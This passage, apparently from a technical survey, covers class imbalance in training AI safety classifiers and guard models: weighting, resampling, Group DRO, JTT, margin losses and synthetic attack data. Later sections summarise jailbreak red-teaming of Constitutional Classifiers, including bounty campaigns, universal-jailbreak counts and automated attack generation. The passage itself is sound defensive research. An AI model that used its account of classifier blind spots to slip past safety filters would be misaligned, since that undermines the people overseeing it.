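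Idrissi and colleagues got a better result from balanced sampling with BERT on CivilComments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% with ordinary training to 67.5%. However, they tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and used a validation set with group labels to choose when to stop training, while LaBonte and colleagues deliberately trained until the loss was close to zero. The two results are compatible if balanced sampling helps early in training and hurts later.

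Undersampling avoids duplicates by discarding most of the safe data. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, it discarded about 87% of the non-toxic comments and had a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, ten points below ordinary training. LaBonte and colleagues identify one way undersampling can do damage, using photographs of birds. Few of the land birds in that dataset appear over water, and undersampling the land birds left the model with even fewer of these examples. A safety dataset has a similar group in its hard negatives, such as a novelist's questions about poison. If 200 of the 9,700 safe examples are of this kind, random undersampling keeps about six of them, and the classifier could easily learn to flag every mention of poison.

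Losing data also matters more when the classifier has many parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses last-layer retraining, in which a developer refits only the final layer of an existing network. Undersampling and weighting perform equally well when there are far more examples than parameters. As the number of parameters per example grows, undersampling leads to more errors on both classes. Cutting 10,000 examples to 600 multiplies the number of parameters per example by about 17.

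Many developers therefore don't fully balance the classes. Mishra and colleagues used both oversampling and undersampling to raise the harmful share of their training data from about 3.7% to 20%. By a rough calculation from their published counts, this means either showing each harmful pair six or seven times or discarding about 85% of the safe pairs. LaBonte and colleagues first remove some of the majority class and then sample the two classes equally. On CivilComments, this combination did better than weights, oversampling or undersampling alone. In the running example, if 1,200 safe conversations were kept, each unsafe one would appear four times per pass instead of 32.

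All of these methods also amplify mislabelled examples. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the safe conversations as unsafe, as in the earlier example, the errors make up about 1% of the training data but carry about 12% of the total weight after full balancing. *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) suggests that such noise is why oversampling generally made small language models worse at predicting health outcomes from phone and wearable-device data. A team that plans to use a large weight would probably gain more from first rereading its few hundred unsafe examples.

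### Weights between none and inverse frequency

Inverse-frequency weights treat the 9,700th safe example as being as informative as the first, although it probably resembles many earlier ones. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, use a simple model of this overlap to derive smaller weights. Suppose a class contains $N$ distinct kinds of example, and the first $n-1$ examples are expected to cover $E_{n-1}$ of them. The next example repeats a kind already covered with probability $E_{n-1}/N$, and otherwise adds a new one. So

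$$E_n = 1 + bE_{n-1}, \quad b = \frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E_n = \frac{1-b^n}{1-b}.$$

The effective number of examples in a class of $n$ examples is $E_n = (1-b^n)/(1-b)$, and the class weight is $1/E_n$. With $b = 0.999$, the 300 unsafe examples have an effective number of about 259 and the 9,700 safe ones about 1,000. An unsafe example then gets 3.9 times the weight of a safe one, compared with 32 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

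| $b$ | Distinct kinds assumed per class | Weight of an unsafe example relative to a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 21 |
| Approaching 1 | No limit | 32.3 |

In practice $b$ has to be tuned, because nobody knows how many kinds of unsafe conversation there are. Cui and colleagues tested it on image datasets in which the largest class had up to 200 times as many examples as the smallest. At the 200-fold imbalance, $b = 0.9999$ cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, from 34.3% to 31.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred narrower classes, the same value raised the error rate from 65.2% to 74.5%. These results are good evidence against using inverse frequency by default, but they come from image networks trained from scratch, so the best values of $b$ may not carry over to a fine-tuned guard model.

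The formula also assumes that every class has the same number of distinct kinds of example, which is doubtful for safety data. Unsafe examples often come from a few attack families, while safe conversations cover almost everything people ask about. If the unsafe class had 100 kinds and the safe class 10,000, the same reasoning would give a weight ratio of about 65, twice the inverse-frequency value. That weight would apply to 300 unsafe examples of only about 95 distinct kinds, which would probably make memorisation worse. When unsafe examples are this repetitive, sampling by attack family addresses the problem more directly than a larger class weight.

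### Turning the scores back into probabilities

A classifier trained on balanced data gives probabilities for a world in which half of all conversations are unsafe. To correct them for live traffic, write Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The odds that a conversation is unsafe equal the prior odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the model sees such a conversation among unsafe cases than among safe ones. Resampling at random within each class changes only the prior odds. If the unsafe share was $\pi'$ in training and is $\pi$ in use, a score $s$ therefore becomes

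$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}.$$

If a model trained with 50% unsafe examples gives a score of 0.90, the odds are 9, and the prior odds in training were 1. At a prevalence of 3%, the prior odds are 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.031, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.031 = 0.28 and the probability is about 0.22. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.009. If the model had been trained with 20% unsafe examples, a score of 0.90 would correspond to a probability of about 0.53 at 3% prevalence.

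The correction never changes the order in which conversations are ranked, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same, but it matters for choosing a threshold. The earlier threshold of 1/21 applies when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. For the model trained on balanced data, it corresponds to a score of 0.62 at 3% prevalence and 0.98 at 0.1%. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 would weight the two kinds of error as the Youden index does.

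If a model was trained with class weights on the original data, developers can make the equivalent correction by dividing the odds by the weight ratio. Both versions assume that the scores were accurate probabilities for the balanced data and that safe and unsafe conversations each look the same in use as in training. A new family of attacks breaks the second assumption. Networks that memorise their training data often give scores too close to 0 or 1, so developers should check the corrected probabilities against a labelled sample of live traffic where they can.

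### When weights lose their effect

Dividing by the weight ratio also assumes that the weights had their intended effect, and in some neural networks they have almost none. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data (epochs) this effect had largely disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, close to the 78% agreement between networks with the same weights but different random starting points.

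This happens because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. When a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making its scores more extreme. For an example that is correct by a margin $m$, the loss is then about $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$we^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 32 has the same effect as reducing an example's margin by $\ln 32$, or about 3.5. That is a large change when margins are around 5, but a small one when they are around 100. As margins grow, the boundary between the classes depends more on where the closest training examples lie and less on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalize this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For a linear classifier, the boundary approaches the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Copying an example 32 times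 doesn't change its position, so training still approaches the same boundary.

By the same argument, repeating unsafe examples wouldn't help in the long run either. Removing safe examples can help, because it changes which examples lie closest to the boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class changed the networks' predictions, and that weights meant to counteract the resulting imbalance failed to do so.

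Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights by ending training before the margins grow too large. L2 regularisation also preserves some of it by penalising large network parameters, which discourages the network from making its scores ever more extreme. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, has no such penalty and didn't help. A drawback of relying on L2 is that the effect of a weight of 32 then depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

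Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the loss function causes the problem, not large networks. They replace the exponential tail $e^{-m}$ with one that shrinks more slowly, such as $1/m$. A weight of 32 then gives a loss of $32/m$, the same as for an unweighted example with a margin 32 times smaller, and this ratio stays constant as margins grow. In their image experiments, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points in accuracy. But their theory covers only linear classifiers, and in the case they analyse, the right weight is the cube of the imbalance. For 9,700 safe and 300 unsafe examples, that would be nearly 34,000, which few developers would try on data with any labelling errors.

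Researchers have tested the fading effect of class weights on fine-tuned language models, but mainly on BERT. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The weights did lose their effect, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. LaBonte and colleagues found something similar on toxic comments, where balancing lost its benefit only over long training. Class weights therefore probably still matter in ordinary fine-tuning. Larger models may fit a few hundred unsafe examples in fewer epochs, but none of these studies followed a guard model with billions of parameters for long enough to see when class weights lost their effect.

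A developer can check this by training the same model with and without weights and comparing their logits on validation data after each epoch. With a weight ratio of 32, the weighted model's logits should be about 3.5 higher on average. If the gap shrinks towards zero as training continues, the weights are losing their effect, and dividing the odds by 32 would make the probabilities too low.

### Weighting a generated verdict

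Guard models such as Llama Guard are language models that write their verdict as text. The model reads a conversation and produces a token, a word or piece of a word, that means "safe" or "unsafe". If the logits for the two verdicts are $z_u$ and $z_s$, and the model gives almost no probability to any other token, the probability of harm is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}},$$

which is the formula from the start of this section with $z = z_u - z_s$. The same weights and corrections therefore apply. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard with the loss on the decision tokens only. Otherwise, the model would also learn to predict the text of each conversation, and the hundreds of tokens in it could outweigh the verdict.

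Two implementation details can change the class weights without anyone noticing. Some guard models list the violated categories after an "unsafe" verdict, so an unsafe example may have four target tokens and a safe one only one. If the loss is averaged over tokens, each unsafe example already counts four times as much, though most of the extra weight goes to naming the category rather than detecting harm. The second detail is that PyTorch's standard weighted cross-entropy divides by the sum of the weights in the batch. If developers process one conversation at a time, as they often do to save memory when fine-tuning large models, the weight cancels out.

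### A factor of 100

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a much larger weight than most of those discussed so far. They trained classifiers to filter harmful web pages out of a language model's training data. Some of these were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, with a linear layer on top that scored the text from 0 (safe) to 5. Most pages scored 0, so the team multiplied the loss on every example with a score above 0 by a constant, which they set to 100 for the larger embedding models. They found that this constant trades recall against F1, and they preferred settings with high recall.

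Class imbalance alone wouldn't justify such a large factor. The training mixture had 30,000 web pages, most of them safe, and 9,000 texts from toxic sources. Even if every web page were safe and every text from a toxic source were unsafe, inverse-frequency weighting would give a ratio of only 3.3. With just two classes, a weight of 100 on unsafe examples would lead an ideal classifier to label a page unsafe whenever its probability of harm in the training mixture exceeded about 1%. That can make sense for filtering, because a developer with billions of web pages can do without many harmless ones. A guard model with the same weight and an unadjusted threshold would refuse many ordinary users.

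Given the other training settings, the weight probably had a real effect. Maini and colleagues first trained the linear layer alone for one epoch, then the whole model for five, with a small penalty on large parameters. They used batches of only eight texts. A single unsafe text in a batch carries 100 / 107, or 93%, of the total weight, so individual steps could be very uneven. The second stage's learning rate of one in a million would have limited how far any single step moved the model.

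## How can training cover the rare attack families?

Balancing by label makes unsafe examples more frequent in training, but it keeps the same mix of attack families. Suppose the 300 unsafe conversations in the earlier example come from six families, with 240 from one, 20 from another and 10 from each of the other four. The table shows each family's share of the training draws under four sampling rules. The last column shows how many times each conversation from a ten-example family appears in 10,000 draws.

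| Sampling rule | Family of 240 | Family of 20 | Each family of 10 | Times each example is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Half unsafe, families in natural shares | 40% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 17 |
| Half unsafe, square-root shares | 24% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 48 |
| Half unsafe, equal shares | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83 |

If sampling balances the labels but leaves the families in their natural shares, four in five unsafe draws still come from the largest family. A classifier that caught every attack in that family and none in the other five would have a recall of 80%, so overall recall would not reveal the failure. Sampling the families equally gives each small family 8.3% of all draws, but the model then sees that family's ten conversations about 83 times as often as under uniform sampling.

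### Sampling by family

Random draws match these shares only on average, while stratified sampling fixes the counts in every batch. For example, every batch of 12 might hold six safe conversations and one from each attack family. If a developer instead drew the 12 at random with the same probabilities, about 35% of batches would contain nothing from a given family. With batches of 48, under 2% would, so stratification matters most to developers who train large models in small batches.

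Showing the same ten conversations 83 times increases the risk of memorisation, as with oversampling by label. Tempered sampling is a compromise between natural and equal shares. A family with $n_g$ examples gets the share

$$p_g = \frac{n_g^{\alpha}}{\sum_h n_h^{\alpha}}$$

of the unsafe draws, where $\alpha = 1$ gives natural shares, $\alpha = 0$ gives equal shares and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the square-root shares in the table. Developers can also lower the unsafe share of the whole. With square-root shares and 20% unsafe examples instead of 50%, the model sees each conversation from a small family about 19 times.

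Equal shares also depend on how the developer divides attacks into families. Splitting the family of 240 into four sub-types would raise its share of the unsafe draws from one in six (17%) to four in nine (44%).

Balancing by topic doesn't solve the problem either. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*DT-Guard*, 2026) built the training set for a guard model at Ant Group from 1.92 million prompts and responses in existing safety data. They had a language model relabel each one, and where the new label disagreed with the original, the model voted three more times. Experts checked unanimous corrections, and examples with split votes became "borderline". The team then sampled 811,897 of the remaining 1.12 million examples (55% safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline), drawing from nine risk categories so that common ones such as discrimination didn't crowd out the rest.

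After this balancing, only 10,972 examples (1.35%) use a jailbreak or another adversarial technique, which is about 3% of the examples with a risky or attacking intent. That could still be enough if the attacks are varied, but the published counts don't break them down by technique. The finished model has a good average F1, at 0.886 on prompts and 0.870 on responses, but none of the team's experiments isolates the balancing, so these scores are little evidence that it helped.

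### Safe examples in the same style

Sampling by family can teach a classifier to treat a style as a sign of harm. Suppose one of the ten-example families is role-play, and 20 of the 9,700 safe conversations are also role-play. In the original data, a third of the role-plays are unsafe. With equal family shares, unsafe role-play makes up 8.3% of the draws and safe role-play about 0.1%, so almost 99% of the role-play in training is harmful. The classifier can then lower its loss by flagging role-play in general, including harmless fiction.

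The remedy is to balance each style across both labels, for example by drawing safe and unsafe role-play equally often. Each group is then a combination of an attribute and a label. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines groups this way for photographs and sentence pairs. If a style has too few safe examples, developers can make more by applying the same transformation to harmless conversations, such as translating a recipe into the language that an attack family uses.

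*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) provides some evidence that closely matched safe data helps, although the matching was by topic. The researchers trained classifiers for chemical-weapons content on synthetic conversations about forbidden and permitted subjects. The permitted subjects included ordinary chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects that the classifier was not meant to catch, such as fraud. Including the permitted conversations improved robustness by over 40%, even though every version also trained on a general pool of harmless text. This is probably because developers have to set a higher threshold for blocking when a classifier can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry, which lets more attacks through.

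A developer may want some styles to trigger a flag regardless of content. Anthropic instructs its input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden content. Adding safe ciphered conversations would contradict that policy. The policy also causes refusals for some users with a harmless interest in ciphers.

### Weighting by the worst group's loss

Fixed sampling shares depend on how many examples a family has, but a small family can be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, sets the weights by loss instead. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on whichever group has the highest:

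$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues do this by keeping a weight $q_g$ for each group. After drawing an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, the algorithm multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1, and multiplies the gradient by $q_g$. If one family's loss stays 0.9 above another's and $\eta$ is 0.01, the first family's weight grows to about 90 times the other's after 500 updates of each. As the extra weight brings that loss down, another family ends up with the highest loss, and its weight starts to grow.

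In one test, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are a misleading cue because they often appear in the dataset's contradictions, so the researchers split the data into six groups by label and by whether these words were present. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling from each group and 77.7% with Group DRO. Average accuracy was 1.4 points lower with Group DRO than with ordinary training. Equal sampling seems to have overemphasised the rarest group and hurt accuracy on the others. On two image datasets, however, it came within six points of Group DRO.

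Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Labelling 300 attacks by technique might take a day or two, but finding the safe examples in each style means searching the other 9,700. Sagawa and colleagues' supplementary experiments suggest that the groups don't have to be exactly right.

Group distributionally robust optimisation also needs regularisation, for the same reason that the effect of class weights fades over long training. When BERT fitted nearly every training example, the loss was close to zero in every group, so there was no worst group left to favour. Worst-group accuracy was then 66.4%, against 65.7% for ordinary training. Early stopping produced the gain on MultiNLI, while a stronger L2 penalty didn't help BERT.

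Small groups are the hardest case, and Group DRO can overfit them, as Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. Sagawa and colleagues partly correct for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.06 for a family of 240 and 0.32 for a family of 10. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on bird photographs from 84.6% to 90.5%. However, the smallest group in their main experiments had 56 examples, and the smallest text group had 1,521. A family of ten is much harder, and holding out three of its examples for validation would leave too few to tune anything.

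Wrong labels can make group DRO give a family the weight that a harder family should get. Suppose annotators wrongly marked two conversations in a family of ten as unsafe. A good classifier gives those two a 5% probability of being unsafe and the other eight 95%, so it judges all ten correctly. But its average loss on the family is about 0.64, because the loss on each wrongly labelled conversation is 3.0. A correctly labelled family in which the classifier gives every attack only a 70% probability has a loss of 0.36. Group DRO would put more weight on the first family and push the classifier towards the annotators' mistakes.

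### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, JTT, for developers who don't know the groups. They first train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model from scratch, showing it each listed example $\lambda$ times per pass and the others once. The first model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, so its errors should include many examples from rare groups.

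Across two image and two text datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the worst-group accuracy gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that a small validation set with group labels was still essential for choosing $\lambda$ and the length of the first stage. A developer wouldn't have these labels for unknown attack families.

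The length of the first stage matters a lot. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that JTT can fail if the first model overfits, since a model that has memorised its training data makes no errors to list. If the first stage stops too early and unsafe examples are rare, the model still labels almost everything safe, so its errors are just the 300 unsafe examples. Repeating them all is the same as oversampling by label and doesn't favour the small families. Balancing the labels in the first stage, or using a lower threshold to define an error, would probably help.

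Mislabelled examples are a bigger problem for JTT than for ordinary training, because when a good first model classifies them correctly, JTT counts the predictions as errors and shows those examples to the second model more often. Suppose the first model catches 200 attacks from the largest family and misses the other 100 unsafe conversations. If annotators also marked 97 safe conversations as unsafe, and the model correctly scores them as safe, the list of errors contains 100 real attacks and 97 mislabelled conversations. About half of the list is then mislabelled, compared with about a quarter of all the "unsafe" labels in the original data. This share grows as the first model improves, because it catches more of the real attacks while the mislabelled conversations stay on the list.

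DT-Guard's training includes a step much like JTT. After the first round, the model answered each training example three times, and Liu, Miao and colleagues trained it further on extra copies of the examples it got wrong every time. Average F1 over prompts and responses rose only from 0.860 to 0.864, but individual prompt benchmarks changed much more. F1 rose from 0.702 to 0.818 on SORRY-Bench and fell from 0.936 to 0.867 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording. The step also taught the model written reasoning for the hard cases, so these results don't isolate the effect of repeating errors. Still, the drop on XSTest is consistent with the extra training making the model too quick to flag.

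### Searching for missed attacks

None of these methods adds information about a family with ten examples, so developers also look for more examples. Labelling random conversations is a very inefficient way to find them. If 0.1% of traffic is unsafe and one family makes up a thirtieth of that unsafe traffic, annotators would read about 30,000 conversations for each example they found.

Active learning uses the current classifier to choose which examples people label. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, OpenAI's 2022 moderation paper, describes an early case. OpenAI's annotators labelled some examples drawn at random, some with high scores, which are more likely to be unsafe, and some with scores near the decision boundary, where the classifier is least sure.

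The weakness is that a classifier can't flag attacks it doesn't recognise. Suppose it flags 1% of safe conversations and most attacks, but only 20% of those in the rare family. Annotators who read everything it flagged would find about one example from that family per 1,600 conversations, roughly 18 times the rate from random labelling. But those examples would come only from the fifth of the family most similar to attacks the classifier already detects. Random sampling corrects for this in principle, but finds very few cases.

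People can search directly for what a classifier misses. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors then looked for injuries the classifier missed, helped by software that suggested changes to the text, and Redwood added what they found to the training data. After several rounds, contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure, but they could still find one. Which failures they found depended on what they and their tools happened to try.

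### Writing attacks with a language model

A language model can write unsafe examples much faster than people can find them, but many are unusable. To produce the 633 generated prompts in *TWGuard*, Chu and colleagues started with 882 harmless prompts. They had a model with its refusals removed write three unsafe versions of each. That would be 2,646 candidates, of which annotators kept about 24%. Since each unsafe prompt began as a safe one, the classifier trains on pairs with similar subjects and wording, which makes subject and wording less useful for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

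Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use generated data on a much larger scale. The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training write requests for each kind, along with harmful and harmless answers, and filtered out refusals. They then varied both the harmful and the harmless training examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that precede a conversation, and applying known jailbreak techniques singly or in combination. More training data and more kinds of alteration generally raised recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Whether such variety also helps with techniques left out of training is a separate question.

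Automated attacks were harder to use. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model with descriptions of known techniques and had it plan and write long attacks. Many of these no longer got an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse, so the team kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what an unguarded model would provide. They also added about as many harmless conversations on the same dangerous topics, such as questions about protecting civilians. These conversations matched the attacks in topic but not in style, so the classifiers could still have learned to treat long, elaborate prompts as a sign of harm. The attacks and the matching conversations usually made up less than 2% of the training data. The team dropped both for the later classifiers, because the harmless conversations were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels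 noisy.

The paper's main results come from different systems. The first was a prototype built for robustness, which would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. An estimated 183 people actively took part, and together they spent more than 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine contained jailbreaks that did so for more than six questions, but Sharma and colleagues think the strongest reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

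The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones (0.38%) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But it didn't go through the human red-teaming, so no system in the paper both had a low refusal rate and was tested against thousands of hours of attacks. The classifiers also still flagged 26% of the harmless chemistry questions in GPQA, which are graduate-level, and 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test.

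### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* closes much of that gap. Its classifiers learn from the same kind of synthetic data, with a constitution that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic mainly changed how it uses them. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, checks every exchange with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combines both outputs. Anthropic trained the probe on only about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges because adding more didn't improve it.

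The probe also has to deal with a shortage of harmful text inside each harmful exchange. It scores a response token by token, but each training label covers the entire exchange. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Anthropic therefore weights the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

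where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average logit over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. Tokens with low scores count for very little, so the probe can call the opening harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a safe exchange gets a large weight. On about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges, the weighting and the averaging each lowered the success rate of attacks, and the combination did best.

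The paper compares four systems. A "serious break" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaks | Attack queries | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
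| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row is Anthropic's newer version of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate differs from 0.38%. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which is the paper's main comparison, and about 29 times less than the older design.

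The evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests. The final system had the lowest rate of serious breaks, but that rate is based on one break in 198,000 queries. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, a difference at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the campaign before testing the last two systems, raising the rewards and replacing four of the eight questions. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious breaks in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. This pooled comparison is better evidence that scoring the whole exchange helps.

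About 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's programme found none for the third system either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

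## What do margin-based and focal losses add?

Class weights lose their effect once a network fits its training data, because the boundary then depends on where the closest examples lie. Margin-based losses act directly on the distance between the boundary and those examples. Focal loss instead shrinks the loss on examples that the model already classifies well. Researchers developed both mainly on images and have run very few tests on safety classifiers.

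### Why a rare class may need a larger margin

We can picture each conversation as a point on a sheet of paper, with the safe ones on the left, the unsafe ones on the right and a straight line between them. The classifier labels everything to the right of the line unsafe. The margin of a class is the distance from the line to that class's nearest training example. If the line moves left without turning, the unsafe margin grows and the safe margin shrinks by the same amount.

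The 9,700 safe points in the running example probably show fairly well how far the safe region extends. The 300 unsafe points show much less about the extent of the unsafe region, so new unsafe conversations will more often fall outside the area the training examples cover, and some will fall on the wrong side of the line. It therefore makes sense to leave more room on the unsafe side.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, calculate how much more. They start from a theoretical upper bound on a class's error rate, which is roughly proportional to $1/(m\sqrt{n})$ for a class with margin $m$ and $n$ training examples. If both classes' error rates matter equally, the best position for the line minimises

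$$\frac{1}{m_u\sqrt{n_u}} + \frac{1}{m_s\sqrt{n_s}}$$

while $m_u + m_s$ stays fixed. At the minimum, sliding the line slightly lowers one term by as much as it raises the other, so

$$\frac{1}{m_u^2\sqrt{n_u}} = \frac{1}{m_s^2\sqrt{n_s}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{m_u}{m_s} = \left(\frac{n_s}{n_u}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Each margin is therefore proportional to $n^{-1/4}$. With 300 unsafe and 9,700 safe examples, the unsafe margin should be about 2.4 times the safe one, which makes it 70% of the gap. The exponent depends on the bound, though. Cao and colleagues note that large networks may satisfy a tighter bound, in which case the margins should be proportional to $n^{-1/3}$ and the ratio would be 3.2.

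### LDAM and its delayed weights

The label-distribution-aware margin loss, or LDAM, builds these margins into cross-entropy. If $m$ is now the lead of the correct label's score over the other label's, the loss with two labels is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta_y - m}\right), \qquad \Delta_y = \frac{C}{n_y^{1/4}},$$

where the developer tunes $C$. If $C$ gives unsafe examples a margin of 0.5, safe ones get 0.21. An unsafe example with a lead of 1.5 then has the same loss as an example with a lead of 1.0 in ordinary training. A network could make these margins trivial by inflating all its scores, but Cao and colleagues rescale the final layer's inputs and weights to length 1, which prevents this.

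"Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss" also delays class weights until late in training. The network trains with unweighted LDAM until the last drop in the learning rate, then with inverse-frequency weights added. Weighting or balanced sampling from the start produced worse internal features than ordinary training did, while late weights mostly adjust the boundary on top of good features. According to the paper, the theory doesn't fully explain why the schedule works.

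In their one text experiment, they removed 90% of the negative movie reviews from the training data and trained a small recurrent network to tell negative reviews from positive ones.

| Method | Errors on positive reviews | Errors on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.9% | 70.8% |
| Balanced sampling | 7.1% | 45.9% |
| Class weights | 5.2% | 42.1% |
| LDAM with delayed weights | 4.9% | 30.8% |

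LDAM with delayed weights made fewer errors on both classes than models trained with class weights or balanced sampling. Changing the threshold of either of those models couldn't have matched it, because lowering one error rate would have raised the other. The comparison with ordinary training is less clear, because lowering the ordinary model's threshold might have removed much of the difference.

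On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, Cao and colleagues reduced the error rate from 42.9% to 35.4% with LDAM alone, to 36.3% with delayed weights alone and to 32.0% with both. Larger margins for rare classes may explain only part of this gain. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a 100-fold imbalance, delayed weights with the same margin for every class reduced the error rate from 29.6% with ordinary training to 24.9%, and making the margins depend on class size lowered it only to 23.0%.

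These networks learned their features from scratch. A guard model starts with features from a pretrained language model, so delaying the weights would probably help it less.

### Adjusting the logits

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, choose the margin from the class frequencies alone. During training, they add the logarithm of each class's share of the data, $\pi_y$, to that class's logit $f_y$:

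$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{f_y + \tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_{k} + \tau\log\pi_{k}}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is normally 1. In use, the model makes its predictions without the added terms. A classifier with a single logit $z$ needs only one offset, the log odds of the unsafe class, as *BeeTLe* (2023) derives in a study of which protein fragments antibodies recognise. With 3% unsafe examples, the offset is

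$$\ln\frac{0.97}{0.03} = 3.48,$$

and the loss uses $z - 3.48$ in place of $z$. An unsafe example with a logit of 0 therefore counts as if the model had given it a 3% probability of harm, so training pushes its logit up strongly. A safe example with a logit of 0 already has a low loss.

With $\tau = 1$, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this loss leads to the lowest possible balanced error, which is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate. LDAM has no such guarantee, even with two classes. Minimising balanced error at 3% prevalence means flagging a group of similar conversations whenever more than 3% of them are unsafe. With the margins of 0.5 and 0.21 above, an ideal model trained with LDAM would flag the group only when more than 47% were unsafe, close to the 50% threshold for ordinary cross-entropy.

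Balanced error is often the wrong target for a safety classifier. Minimising it is the same as maximising the Youden index, which puts far too much weight on misses when unsafe cases are rare. Of the two thresholds compared earlier, the lenient one (90% recall, 1% false positives) has a balanced error of 5.5% and the strict one (60% recall, 0.05% false positives) has 20%. The lenient threshold has the lower balanced error at every prevalence, even though the strict one had the lower expected loss at 0.1% prevalence when a miss was weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm.

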